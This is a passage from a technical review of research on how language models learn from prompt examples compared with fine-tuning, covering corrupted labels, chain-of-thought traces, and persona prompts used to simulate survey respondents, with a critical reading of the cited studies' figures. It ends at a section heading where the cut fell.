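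Success with abstract labels doesn't prove that a model learned the task from its examples, because it could recognise that the reviews differ in sentiment and then learn only that "7" means positive. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this might count as an advanced form of recognition. Kossen and colleagues provide stronger evidence of learning. They gave models private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked who wrote each one. The models could not have learned these two people's styles in pretraining, yet all but one did better than guessing, and the LLaMA-2 models improved with more examples.

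How much a model recognises a task it already knows, and how much it learns the task from the examples, may depend on its pretraining. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that when pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can efficiently pick up one of those tasks from a prompt, mostly by identifying it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

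### Flipped and meaningless labels

Flipping the labels on a prompt's examples tests whether a model recognises a task it already knows or learns the task from the examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) put 16 examples of each label in the prompt and scored the answers against the true labels. A model would keep its usual accuracy if it ignored the flipped examples and score 0% if it followed them perfectly.

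Flipping the labels in the examples had little effect on small models. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so its answers matched the flipped labels more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about the level of guessing. Larger models also did better when "foo" and "bar" replaced the real labels. On two of the harder datasets, two smaller models from OpenAI's Codex family did no better than guessing, while the largest scored above 80%.

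Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest model, but worse at following flipped labels. PaLM followed flipped labels often enough that its accuracy fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below guessing. Training on ordinary instructions seems to have made the models rely more on the usual meanings of label words.

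Kossen and colleagues dispute the sharp division by model size. In their tests, models of many sizes partly learned flipped labels, but even the largest remained less certain about them than about normal labels, and adding examples stopped helping before the gap closed. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped when there were few examples but not when there were many. Arbitrary labels were easier to learn than flipped ones and harder than normal ones, as one would expect if pretraining gives each label word a meaning that the examples have to overcome.

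Newer small models show the same partial effect. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. With eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 92.5% of film review sentences correctly when the examples' labels were right and 47.4% when they were flipped, so in the flipped case it reliably followed neither the true labelling nor the flipped one.

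Krishna Kumar's accuracy figures suggest that eight examples with flipped labels were enough to disrupt the model's usual rule but not to replace it. Krishna Kumar draws the stronger conclusion that models of this size cannot override the meanings of labels at all, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which no answer can do, so it is always zero.

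*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) seems to contradict Krishna Kumar, because it reports that every model tested could learn flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding the text. The difference may lie mostly in the scoring. That study counted answers that followed the flipped rule as correct, and reported how much the examples improved this score. On the film review sentences, Llama agreed with the flipped labels about 10% of the time without examples and 53% with eight. That result could be read as either a large gain from learning or a failure to flip.

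### When every example has the same label

Random labels still show the model which labels exist. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, removed that information by giving all eight examples the same label. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights read short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" and had to answer "dog" or "cat". When every example carried the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to 12% or less in every model. Qwen3-8B got 42% right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, and 0% with eight "cat" labels.

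Liu also replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". The models put 42–67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that this counts against the Bayesian account, since a Bayesian learner should learn nothing from varied nonsense. That seems wrong, because a learner could still infer which words can be labels, and that "dog" is not one of them, without being able to infer which label goes with which animal. The result fits Min and colleagues' finding that the set of labels matters more than the pairing.

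The collapse may depend on the prompt not describing the task. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, gave GPT-4o examples of only the negative class in tasks such as checking a path through a maze. Average accuracy was at least as high as with examples of both classes. Most of these prompts described the task, so the model could learn from the description that both answers were possible. GPT-4o is also far more capable than the models Liu tested.

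### Asking the model to state the rule

One might expect a model that can write down the rule behind its examples to pay closer attention to them. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) asked GPT-4o to write rules for distinguishing, for instance, truthful hotel reviews from fake ones or funny Reddit posts from unfunny ones, then used those rules to classify new cases.

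The 30 examples barely affected accuracy. The best of five rules averaged 68.6% across five tasks with or without them. Randomizing or flipping the labels usually changed accuracy by less than 3 points. The largest drop was about 4.5 points, on hotel reviews, where flipping the labels changed nearly half of the predictions.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to prior beliefs that examples can't override. Their results clearly show that GPT-4o wrote rules from general knowledge, but they are weaker evidence that examples can't override those beliefs. Correct examples didn't help either, so GPT-4o may have been unable to find a useful pattern in 30 examples, whatever their labels. Labelled data did help when Liu and colleagues scored the rules on a validation set and asked GPT-4o to improve the best ones, which raised average accuracy to about 70%.

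### Order and wording

Several early studies found that models are sensitive to how a prompt is arranged and formatted. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) showed that models favour labels that are common in the prompt or appear near its end. Lu and colleagues (2022) found that the order of examples has large effects, and Sclar and colleagues (2024) found the same for small format changes that don't alter the meaning.

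Kossen and colleagues tested the effect of example order by changing the labelling rule partway through the prompt. One prompt had normal labels followed by an equal number of flipped ones, and another had the flipped labels first. In both cases, the models tended to follow whichever rule came last. A developer who corrects a mistake in a prompt may therefore get better results by putting the correction near the question.

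Order matters much less when there are many examples that agree. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine artificial tasks with up to 100 examples, and found that shuffling the examples changed accuracy only slightly. Replacing the instructions with random words greatly reduced accuracy when there were few examples, but as examples were added, accuracy came close to the level reached with real instructions. De Wynter explains this with a formula in which the instructions and each example all contribute one factor to the probability of an answer, so the instructions are one factor in three when there are two examples and one in 101 when there are 100.

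Yoo and colleagues found that describing the task in more detail made models less sensitive to wrong labels in the examples, without lowering accuracy. Presumably the description helps the model recognise the task, so it relies less on the examples.

De Wynter's models still did worse when the test inputs differed in kind from the examples, especially with prompts that asked for reasoning steps. The study can't show whether Min and colleagues' main result, that random labels do little harm, still holds, because its random-label test also randomised the correct answers, leaving no right rule to find. It also excluded reasoning models. Liu did replicate the result, but only on small base models. Whether it holds for the strongest models of late 2026 is uncertain. Larger models tend to make more use of the labels, which suggests that the strongest models would too, but the effect of instruction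 tuning on PaLM suggests the opposite.

### The same corruptions in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning depends on the labels in a way that prompting need not, because the loss measures how well the model predicts them. Suppose the developer flips the labels on the eight film reviews from the earlier example, and the model's probabilities for the two labels add up to 1. The flipped labels then have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.8, and the loss starts at 1.13 instead of 0.58.

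With flipped labels, the largest gradient comes from the review that the model was most sure about, because 1 − p is 0.9 there instead of 0.1. A strong prior belief therefore increases the gradient from a flipped label during training, whereas it makes flipped labels harder to follow in a prompt.

Learning one rule, to swap the two labels, would lower the loss on all eight reviews, so the fine-tuned model would probably swap the labels on new reviews too. Random labels follow no shared rule. With enough epochs the model could still memorise them one by one, but this would teach it nothing useful about new reviews and could damage what it already knew.

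These are predictions from how training works. No published experiment seems to have compared the effects of the same corrupted labels in the prompt and in the training data. Min and colleagues contrast their results with ordinary supervised training, where correct pairs are essential and accuracy rises quickly with more data, but they did not fine-tune on random labels. Krishna Kumar recommends fine-tuning for tasks where labels have unusual meanings, but did not test this either. The meanings that a model learns for label words in pretraining still matter in fine-tuning. Kossen and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2021), who found that replacing the natural label words made fine-tuned models less accurate.

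The closest direct evidence concerns facts rather than labels. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) describes a language model fine-tuned on the home cities of invented people. The prompt then gave a different city for one of these people and asked where that person lived. Before fine-tuning, the model repeated the city in the prompt. For a person called Trrrrqe, the fine-tuned model gave another city and assigned the one in the prompt a probability of less than one in a billion. For several other names it followed the prompt, so training had made only some of the facts strong enough to override the prompt.

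## Reasoning traces in the prompt and in the training data

An example with a reasoning trace has more parts to corrupt than a review with a label. Suppose a developer starts a prompt with this solved word problem: "A cinema sells 40 tickets at £6 and 25 at £8. How much money does it take? 40 × 6 = 240, 25 × 8 = 200 and 240 + 200 = 440. The answer is 440." The developer then adds a new problem and the words "Think step by step", and the model writes out its calculation before its answer.

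People often use "chain of thought" for the worked calculation (an example trace), the request to think step by step (an instruction) and the calculation that the model writes (its own trace). The example trace demonstrates a way of reasoning, while the instruction only asks for reasoning. If e is the example traces, i the instruction, x the new problem, r the model's own trace and y its answer, then

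p(r, y | e, i, x) = p(r | e, i, x) × p(y | r, e, i, x)

An example trace can therefore help by leading the model to write a better r, but it adds little if the model writes an equally good r from the instruction alone.

### The original experiments

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight examples with reasoning traces by hand and put them before each problem. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models over ordinary few-shot prompts. PaLM, with 540 billion weights, also beat a fine-tuned GPT-3 that used a second model to check its solutions, but PaLM is about three times as large, so this was not a fair test of prompting against fine-tuning.

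The traces helped only models with roughly 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical traces and did worse than they did with ordinary examples.

Wei and colleagues then changed the example traces to see what made them work. Traces that contained only an equation hardly helped on GSM8K, though they did help on problems with one or two steps. Replacing the trace with a row of dots, one for each character of the equation, gave about the same accuracy as examples without traces. The dots were meant to test whether extra computation explains the gain, but the test is weak because an equation is much shorter than a full trace and the models had not been trained to use dots.

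Putting the trace after the answer didn't help either. The prompt still contains all the example reasoning, but the model answers before writing any reasoning of its own. This suggests that example traces worked by changing what the model wrote before it answered.

### Example traces and newer models

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, repeated the test on newer instruction-tuned models, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. Prompts without examples did best on GSM8K when Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed number. Examples had seemed to help at first because the scoring software took the last number in the output as the answer, whether or not it was in the box. In one case, the model correctly boxed 6, but the software read 12. The examples had mainly taught the models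 to end their answers in a way the software could score correctly.

With the corrected scoring, they tried seven ways of choosing eight examples on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The examples usually made no difference or lowered accuracy, and any gain from varying their number was only about 0.2 points. Weaker models such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B still gained significantly from examples, so the original result holds for the kind of model it was found in.

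Cheng and colleagues then corrupted the examples given to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion weights. They replaced half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word with "XXX". Some examples had ordinary traces, some had answers by the stronger Qwen2.5-Max, and some had long traces by DeepSeek-R1. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write a long trace, often with checks and changes of approach, before it answers. In most cases accuracy hardly fell, and the largest model sometimes did slightly better with half of the tokens replaced.

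Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models ignore the examples. They also found that attention in Qwen2.5-7B was weak on the examples and strong on the instruction and the new problem. This finding adds little support, because the main analysis covers one question and one attention head in the last layer. Eight worked examples also contain far more tokens than one question, so each example token can receive little attention even if the examples together receive a lot.

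Another of their results suggests that models do not ignore the examples completely. Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K with eight examples as with none, but it got different questions wrong. It made 91 errors in both settings, 92 only without examples and 91 only with them. The examples affected what the model wrote, but they caused about as many errors as they prevented.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen so many worked solutions in training that they no longer need them in the prompt. The difference between older and newer models fits this explanation, but the models also differ in many other ways. Every prompt included the instruction to reason, so the study doesn't show whether strong models still need that instruction.

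### Noisy, unrelated and very numerous examples

Later tests partly support this. In *EffiReason-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B up to 12 examples and deleted, reordered or repeated their steps, or changed some numbers and connecting words. Accuracy with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting fell little, and it also stayed fairly stable when the examples came from another subject, such as logic puzzles before a mathematics problem.

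Corrupted examples did more harm when the prompt asked for an unusual style of reasoning. They did the most harm to two methods that make the model write very short notes, especially in mathematics. A third method, in which the model writes an outline and then expands it, improved as Huang and colleagues added examples. So examples may still matter when they show a format that the model wouldn't use by default.

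*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu et al., 2026) presents stronger evidence that example traces can help, using up to 128 of them. Models not specially trained to reason, including Llama 3.3 70B, gave unstable results and often got worse with more examples. Reasoning models generally improved. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry problems rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, while the traces it generated became 24% shorter.

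But the gains were uneven. Qwen3-14B scored 65.1% on geometry with 64 examples, so its whole improvement came from the last doubling, from 64 to 128. On questions about detective stories, its score fell from 76.0% with 16 examples to 72.7% with 128. GPT-5.2 improved on those questions, from 80.5% to 85.7%, but gained nothing on geometry.

Chung and colleagues also tested whether the content of the traces mattered. They kept every question and answer but gave all the examples the trace from the first one, so it matched only one question. This did no harm with 16 examples, but with 128, Qwen3-8B fell from 67.0% to 65.8% and Qwen3-14B from 73.1% to 70.6%. They take these drops as evidence that the models learn procedures from the traces. But Qwen3-8B scored 57.6% with 16 examples, so it kept more than four-fifths of its gain from 16 to 128 examples when nearly all the traces were wrong. Most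 of that gain must have come from something other than correct traces, such as the extra questions and answers.

Choosing examples that resemble the new problem works well for classification, but it also failed here. The most similar problems gave worse results than the least similar ones, perhaps because two problems can look alike but need different methods. The models did better with traces they had written than with the dataset's solutions, even when their own traces led to wrong answers.

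### Training on long traces

Fine-tuning on long traces has much larger effects. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) call it a crucial foundation for reasoning models. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 raised its score on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, from 16.7% to 56.7%. Its score on MATH-500, an easier set, rose from 84.8% to 90.8%. The trained model questioned its own steps and tried other approaches, as R1 does.

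LoRA worked about as well as full fine-tuning, and 7,000 traces from another reasoning model, QwQ, worked about as well as 17,000. But full fine-tuning on the R1 traces lowered accuracy on multilingual grade-school mathematics from 42.3% to 33.7%.

The traces had to be long. When Li and colleagues trained the model on ordinary short solutions, its MATH-500 score fell to 70.4%. These solutions came from a different source, so their length may not be the only reason. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar gap with Llama-3.1-8B. Its MATH-500 score levelled off below 55% with short traces, however many were used, but passed 70% with long ones and was still improving. *Select2Reason* (2025) reports that training on the shortest traces in a dataset brought little gain, and sometimes a loss.

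Very small models can learn the style of a long trace without its benefits. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on long traces generated by R1. More than 60% of its wrong answers were due to repetition, and in one of them it wrote "wait" 577 times.

### Corrupting the traces in training

Li and colleagues then trained the same 32-billion-weight model on 4,618 traces by QwQ, corrupting them in different ways. They changed either the content of individual steps or the order and selection of steps. These are the average scores on four sets of mathematics problems, with the share of the digits, keyword sentences or steps that they changed:

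| Change to the training traces | Mild | Strong | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits replaced at random | 64.5 (20%) | 62.0 (70%) | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 62.3 (20%) | 65.9 (50%) | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 (33%) | 57.2 (67%) | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 (33%) | 53.5 (67%) | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other traces | 63.7 (33%) | 52.0 (67%) | 44.5 |

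The model averaged 54.2 before training and 66.3 after training on intact traces. (The paper's table lists the average before training as 56.7, but the four scores average 54.2.) After training only on traces that reached a wrong answer, the model still averaged 63.1.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model learns the structure of the reasoning and that the content of each step hardly matters. The results in the middle column fit this well. Shuffling, deleting or replacing two-thirds of the steps removes most or all of the benefit, while randomising 70% of the digits lowers the score by only about four points. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, since removing half of the keyword sentences did less harm than removing a fifth.

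But the result for completely random digits, by far the worst in the table, doesn't fit. A simple calculation may explain why the collapse is so sudden. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% plus a tenth of 70%), and each wrong digit 7% of the time. A model trained on this text can learn that the right digit is the most likely one. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, so the model can't learn from them which one is right. The experiment shows that training can average out a lot of random error in the content, but not that the content is unimportant.

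When trained on traces with shuffled steps, the model learned to imitate the surface of the reasoning. It started more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. When it was trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted, its responses were nine times as long as the original model's but no more accurate.

A trace doesn't have to be complete, however. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) cut one block from the middle of long traces, removing about 20% of the tokens in their training data. After training on the shortened traces, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 75.2% on three benchmarks, compared with 73.5% after training on full traces. Qwen3-8B averaged 67.5%, compared with 65.8%. Keeping only the end of each trace gave worse results than keeping all of it.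 Keeping only the beginning was also worse, except in the 32B model.

This may agree with Li and colleagues more than it seems. Deleting a third of 100 steps at random leaves about 22 gaps, while cutting out one block leaves one. After a block cut, most steps still follow from the step before, so the trace contains many more examples of one step leading to the next. The middle of a long trace also often repeats checks or follows approaches that fail.

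### The same damage in a prompt and in training

Shuffling reasoning traces does much less harm in a prompt than in training data. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled every word of the example traces in the prompt, Qwen2.5 models solved about as many problems as before. When Li and colleagues made the milder change of shuffling whole steps in the training traces, a model from the same family lost most of what it would have gained from training.

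There are two likely reasons. First, intact example traces hardly helped these models, so corrupting them could not take much away. Second, training on nonsense makes a model more likely to write nonsense, whereas a model with a corrupted prompt can still solve the problem as if the examples weren't there. Bad traces in a prompt therefore mostly remove the benefit that good ones would have given, while bad traces in training can leave a model far worse than it started, as the score of 2.7 shows.

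None of these groups gave one model the same traces both in its context and as training data, so their results are not a matched comparison. The closest comparison is between two studies that both used R1 traces and Qwen2.5 models. Cheng and colleagues reported that up to four traces in the prompt did not teach the models to check their own work, while in the other study, training on 17,000 traces did. That difference could be due to the method or to the number of traces.

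It would be hard to use the same number of traces in the prompt and in fine-tuning. The traces in *OpenThoughts* (2025), a dataset for training reasoning models, average 11,600 tokens before compression. Only 11 traces of that length fit in the 131,000-token window that Chung and colleagues used for Qwen models. A researcher could fine-tune on the same 11, but so few might have little effect in training either.

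Prompts can sometimes bring out long reasoning traces, although *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) notes that prompted models often write short or shallow ones. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes BOLT, a method by Pang and colleagues (2025) that puts a few examples in the context of an ordinary instruction-tuned model to make it write long traces. BOLT then fine-tunes on those traces so that the model reasons this way without the examples.

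### How much of the ability was already there

If a few thousand traces are enough, training may mostly make a model use abilities it already has. Li and colleagues gave the untrained model several attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. A single attempt by their trained model was about as good as 2 to 16 attempts by the untrained one. Llama-3.1-8B, which did poorly even with eight attempts, also gained little from training. Yeo and colleagues likewise argue that base models can already correct errors, and that training makes them do so more often.

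Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, tried to bring out this ability without changing the weights. They ran long, self-checking answers and short ones through a model and looked for activations that differed strongly between the two. Most were in the last few layers. The software then inserts the word "wait" after a sentence with at least five digits and amplifies 150 of these activations. If A is an activation's normal value and t is the number of tokens since "wait", the new value is

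A′ = A × (1 + α f(t)), where f(t) = a − b log(t + c)

The constants a, b and c come from the model's normal activations after "wait", which rise sharply and then fade, and α sets the strength.

Zhao and colleagues inserted "wait" into the output of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and amplified some of its activations. Its score rose from 69.2% to 72.0% on MATH-500 and from 45.0% to 57.5% on a set of 40 competition problems. Inserting "wait" alone lowered both scores. The share of MATH-500 answers with signs of self-checking rose from 10% to 49%, but the researchers measured this by counting phrases such as "wait", which their own software had inserted.

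The gains were much smaller than those from training, and the traces were not really long. On MATH-500, the average answer grew from 328 to 369 tokens, whereas answers from Li and colleagues' larger model grew from 684 to 3,972 after training on intact traces. The method also relied on a trained reasoning model to write the long answers. Changing activations can therefore trigger some self-checking in a base model, but it has not been shown to replace fine-tuning.

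### Losing the traces again

Further fine-tuning can stop a reasoning model from reasoning before it answers. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) used LoRA to train four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. Each target response had a short explanation and an answer, but no separate reasoning trace.

In Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry answers with a complete trace fell to 0%, while accuracy rose to 50–57%. Checking only accuracy would have missed the loss of complete traces. This doesn't show that the models had stopped reasoning altogether, because they could still use the explanation to work towards an answer.

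After the chemistry training, Qwen3-8B also did worse on math. It wrote a complete trace for only 60% of the GSM8K problems, and its accuracy fell to 80%. When it did write a complete trace, it got 98% right. The model still seems able to reason but does so less often, though it may also have written complete traces more often on easier problems.

This happens because the training text for Qwen3 normally includes an empty space where the trace would be, so leaving that space empty lowers the loss. When Twist and colleagues left the tokens for the empty space out of the loss, most of the models kept many more of their traces and still learned some chemistry. Another remedy, adding traces written by GPT-5 mini to the training data, preserved almost all of the traces in a Llama model trained on R1's output, but in Olmo-3-7B the share of complete traces on GSM8K fell to 22%.

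### How far answers depend on the model's own trace

Shortening a model's own trace does a lot of harm on some tasks and none on others. Huang and colleagues tested Chain-of-Draft, a prompt that limits each reasoning step to a few words, on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | Average tokens, normal and short | Accuracy, normal and short |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 579 and 145 | 75.0% and 14.8% |
| GSM8K | 293 and 46 | 90.6% and 64.8% |
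| LogiQA (logic questions) | 472 and 27 | 51.9% and 49.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 286 and 8 | 80.0% and 82.5% |

The model didn't need a reasoning trace for the commonsense questions, since eight tokens leave almost no room for reasoning, but it needed most of one for mathematics. Larger Qwen2.5 models had a smaller drop in mathematics, so the unfamiliar style may explain part of the drop.

When Chung and colleagues turned off Qwen3-14B's separate reasoning trace, with 128 examples in the prompt, its geometry score fell from 73.1% to 65.8%, but its score on the detective stories did not change. The model could still write some steps in its answer, so these results may understate how much it depends on written reasoning.

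Removing one part of a finished trace has less effect. Hwang and colleagues removed a section from the beginning, middle or end of a trace and had the model answer again. The answers changed least when the missing section came from the middle. The researchers also replaced each section with text the model wrote itself and measured the perplexity of the original answer, which is lower when the answer is more predictable to the model. Perplexity was 1.54 with the full trace, 1.56 with a new beginning, 1.52 with a new middle and 1.58 with a new end. These differences are tiny, since a perplexity of 1.54 means an average probability of about 0.65 per token and 1.58 means about 0.63.

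The model may still have needed the trace to reach its answer. If someone deletes "40 × 6 = 240" from the cinema calculation, the model can copy the answer from "240 + 200 = 440", even if it originally needed the deleted step to write that line.

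## Personas tested on task accuracy and on real people's answers

People write persona prompts for three purposes. A developer who writes "You are an expert in medicine" usually wants more correct answers. "You are a warm, plain-spoken nurse" sets the model's tone. Someone who writes "You are Ann, 67, a retired nurse from a small town" may be trying to predict how a real person like Ann would answer a survey.

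Each purpose needs its own test: an answer key for the expert, a comparison of style for the nurse, and Ann's own answers for Ann. A model can sound just like Ann and still get her opinions wrong. Later sections cover research that looks for personas in a model's activations and research that uses persona prompts during training.

### Expert personas and irrelevant details

Early studies disagreed about whether expert personas raise accuracy. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 papers that had used personas for this purpose. Fifteen had tested only OpenAI models, and some had not compared results with and without a persona. The researchers then tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 sets of questions about mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge.

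They started from what a persona ought to do. An expert persona should at least not lower accuracy, and a detail unrelated to the task should have no effect. For a persona p and a task T, they measured

M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

where M is accuracy and ∅ means no persona. For irrelevant details, they took the lowest result over 12 names ("Your name is Gustavo") or six favourite colours. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly with no persona and between 63% and 72% with the various names, its score is −7.

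Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. In most of these cases, they made no significant difference. Llama-3.1-70B had the best result, improving on 37% of tasks and getting worse on none when the persona was an expert in the question's subfield. Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks when the persona was a very narrow expert, twice as many as it improved on.

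Narrow expert personas did better than broad ones on average, but the gain was only 0.8 percentage points for each step in a sequence such as "history", "ancient history", "Minoan civilization". Another language model wrote these personas from each question. A persona that mentions Minoan civilization also reveals the question's topic, so some of the gain may come from that hint.

Irrelevant names and colours significantly changed the results on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drops were almost 30 points. Using the worst of 12 names makes a drop more likely to appear by chance, but a separate analysis found that names and colours also lowered accuracy on average. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

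The two largest Llama and Gemma models usually followed a persona's level of education, so they did worse as an "uneducated" person than as a graduate. This suggests that a persona can keep a model from using knowledge it has, but cannot add knowledge missing from its weights.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried two methods. They told the models to ignore irrelevant details, or had them answer without a persona and then revise the answer with one. Both methods made models of at least 70 billion weights more robust but lowered the accuracy of smaller ones. All nine models date from 2024, so newer ones may be less sensitive to a name or a colour. For a developer who wants correct answers, the safest persona in these tests was a relevant expert with no added biography, but even that often made no difference.

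### Predicting a real person's answers

The best-known attempt to simulate particular people is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and put each person's transcript in a language model's context. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that these agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

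The 85% score is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, so it is not the share of answers the agents got right. Suppose Ann answers the same questions twice and gives the same answer both times to 80% of them. An agent that matches 68% of her answers then scores 68/80, or 85%. The adjustment is reasonable because a model shouldn't be expected to predict Ann's answers more accurately than she does herself.

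*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on copying people's personalities, compares this with about 70% for agents that had only a person's demographic details, and attributes the extra 15 points to the interview. The interview format may not be essential, since the Human–AI Coevolution catalogue's entry on the work lists 83% for agents built from interviews, 82% for agents built from survey answers and 86% for agents built from both.

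This kind of score mixes the ability to predict common answers with the ability to predict how individuals differ. Many survey questions have a common answer, so a model that gives it for everyone will often be right about Ann without knowing anything about her. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) separated the two abilities. They also found that only six of 52 empirical papers supporting the use of simulated people had checked predictions against each person's answers to several questions, and that none of the six had compared its model with simply predicting the average answer for everyone.

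### One answer in four parts

Suppose a survey asks how much people support a tax on sugary drinks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer, which Ahn and colleagues call the item mean, is 40. Ann answers 75, so her deviation from the item mean is +35.

Four weeks later she answers the same question with 65, a deviation of +25 if the average has not moved. We can take the midpoint, +30, as her stable opinion, which leaves +5 in her first answer as noise. Suppose Ann also tends to give higher answers than other people, by 5 points on average over all the questions in the survey. Her first answer then breaks down like this:

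75 = 40 (item mean) + 5 (Ann in general) + 25 (Ann on this question) + 5 (noise)

A model should predict 40 if it has no information about Ann, and 45 if it is told that she gives high answers. To reach 70, it needs information that bears on her opinion of this tax, and no model can predict the last 5 points.

Ahn and colleagues estimated the size of each part from Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which about 2,000 people answered some questions twice. Noise made up 38.8% of the variance in deviations, people's general tendencies 6.4%, and their stable opinions on particular questions 54.8%. Even a perfect model could therefore explain only 61.2% of the variance, most of which comes from those stable opinions.

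They then compared language models with a baseline that predicts each person's answer as the average of the other participants' answers. This baseline was more accurate in all four of their datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on scales of 100. On Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini was 89.0% as accurate as people reproducing their own answers, while the baseline was 92.6% as accurate.

The four datasets did not include Park, Zou and colleagues' data, so this comparison does not refute their result. The gap between their interview agents and their demographic agents also suggests that the interviews contained information about individuals. But the comparison shows that a normalised score of 85% or more is possible without such information. The average is a baseline here and cannot always be used as an alternative method, because a researcher can compute it only after asking other people the same question.

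### How much a longer persona adds

To see how well a model tells people apart, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the human item mean from both the real answers and the predictions. They then took the squared correlation between the two sets of deviations, which is the share of the variance that the predictions explain. These are the results for GPT-4.1 on the Megastudy, a set of new studies with participants from the same pool as Twin-2K-500:

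| Persona in the prompt | Approximate length in tokens | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|
| None, only instructions | 50 | 0.10% |
| Demographic details | 120 | 2.19% |
| Summary of the person's psychology | 500 | 2.50% |
| Full record of earlier surveys | 2,100 | 4.44% |

The full record was about 17 times as long as the demographic details and explained twice as much of the variation, but the total was still tiny at 4.44%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.21. The predictions did contain real information about each person, however. When Ahn and colleagues matched each person's predictions to someone else in the same study, the share explained never rose above 0.04% in 10,000 attempts.

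Other models did no better with the full record. GPT-5 explained 2.19% and Gemini 3 Pro 2.81%. Sampling differences may account for part of the gap, because GPT-4.1 fell to 3.05% when it did not always choose the most probable answer. The comparison includes no model released in 2026, so it does not show whether the strongest current models would do better.

A persona helps most when it contains something close to the question. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about people's own support for policies, GPT-4.1-mini's predictions of question-specific opinions accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variance. On 29 questions outside that task, they accounted for 0.4 points, even though people's opinions on those questions were almost as stable. An older set of GPT-3 predictions about American voters explained 21% of the variance in ideology and 19% in party identification, but almost none in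 patriotism.

This may also help explain why the interviews worked as well as they did. In two hours, people are likely to mention many of the subjects in a general social survey. Demographic details and personality scores would be unlikely to reveal what Ann thinks of a tax on sugary drinks, but a remark about her diabetic patients might.

Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical method, to the same records that the personas came from. It explained 9.00% of the variance on the Megastudy and 15.35% on Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.44% and 5.28% for the language models. The regression had an advantage because it learned from other participants' answers to the question under test, but the result still shows that the records contain information about individuals that the prompted models did not use.

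### Fine-tuning on people's answers

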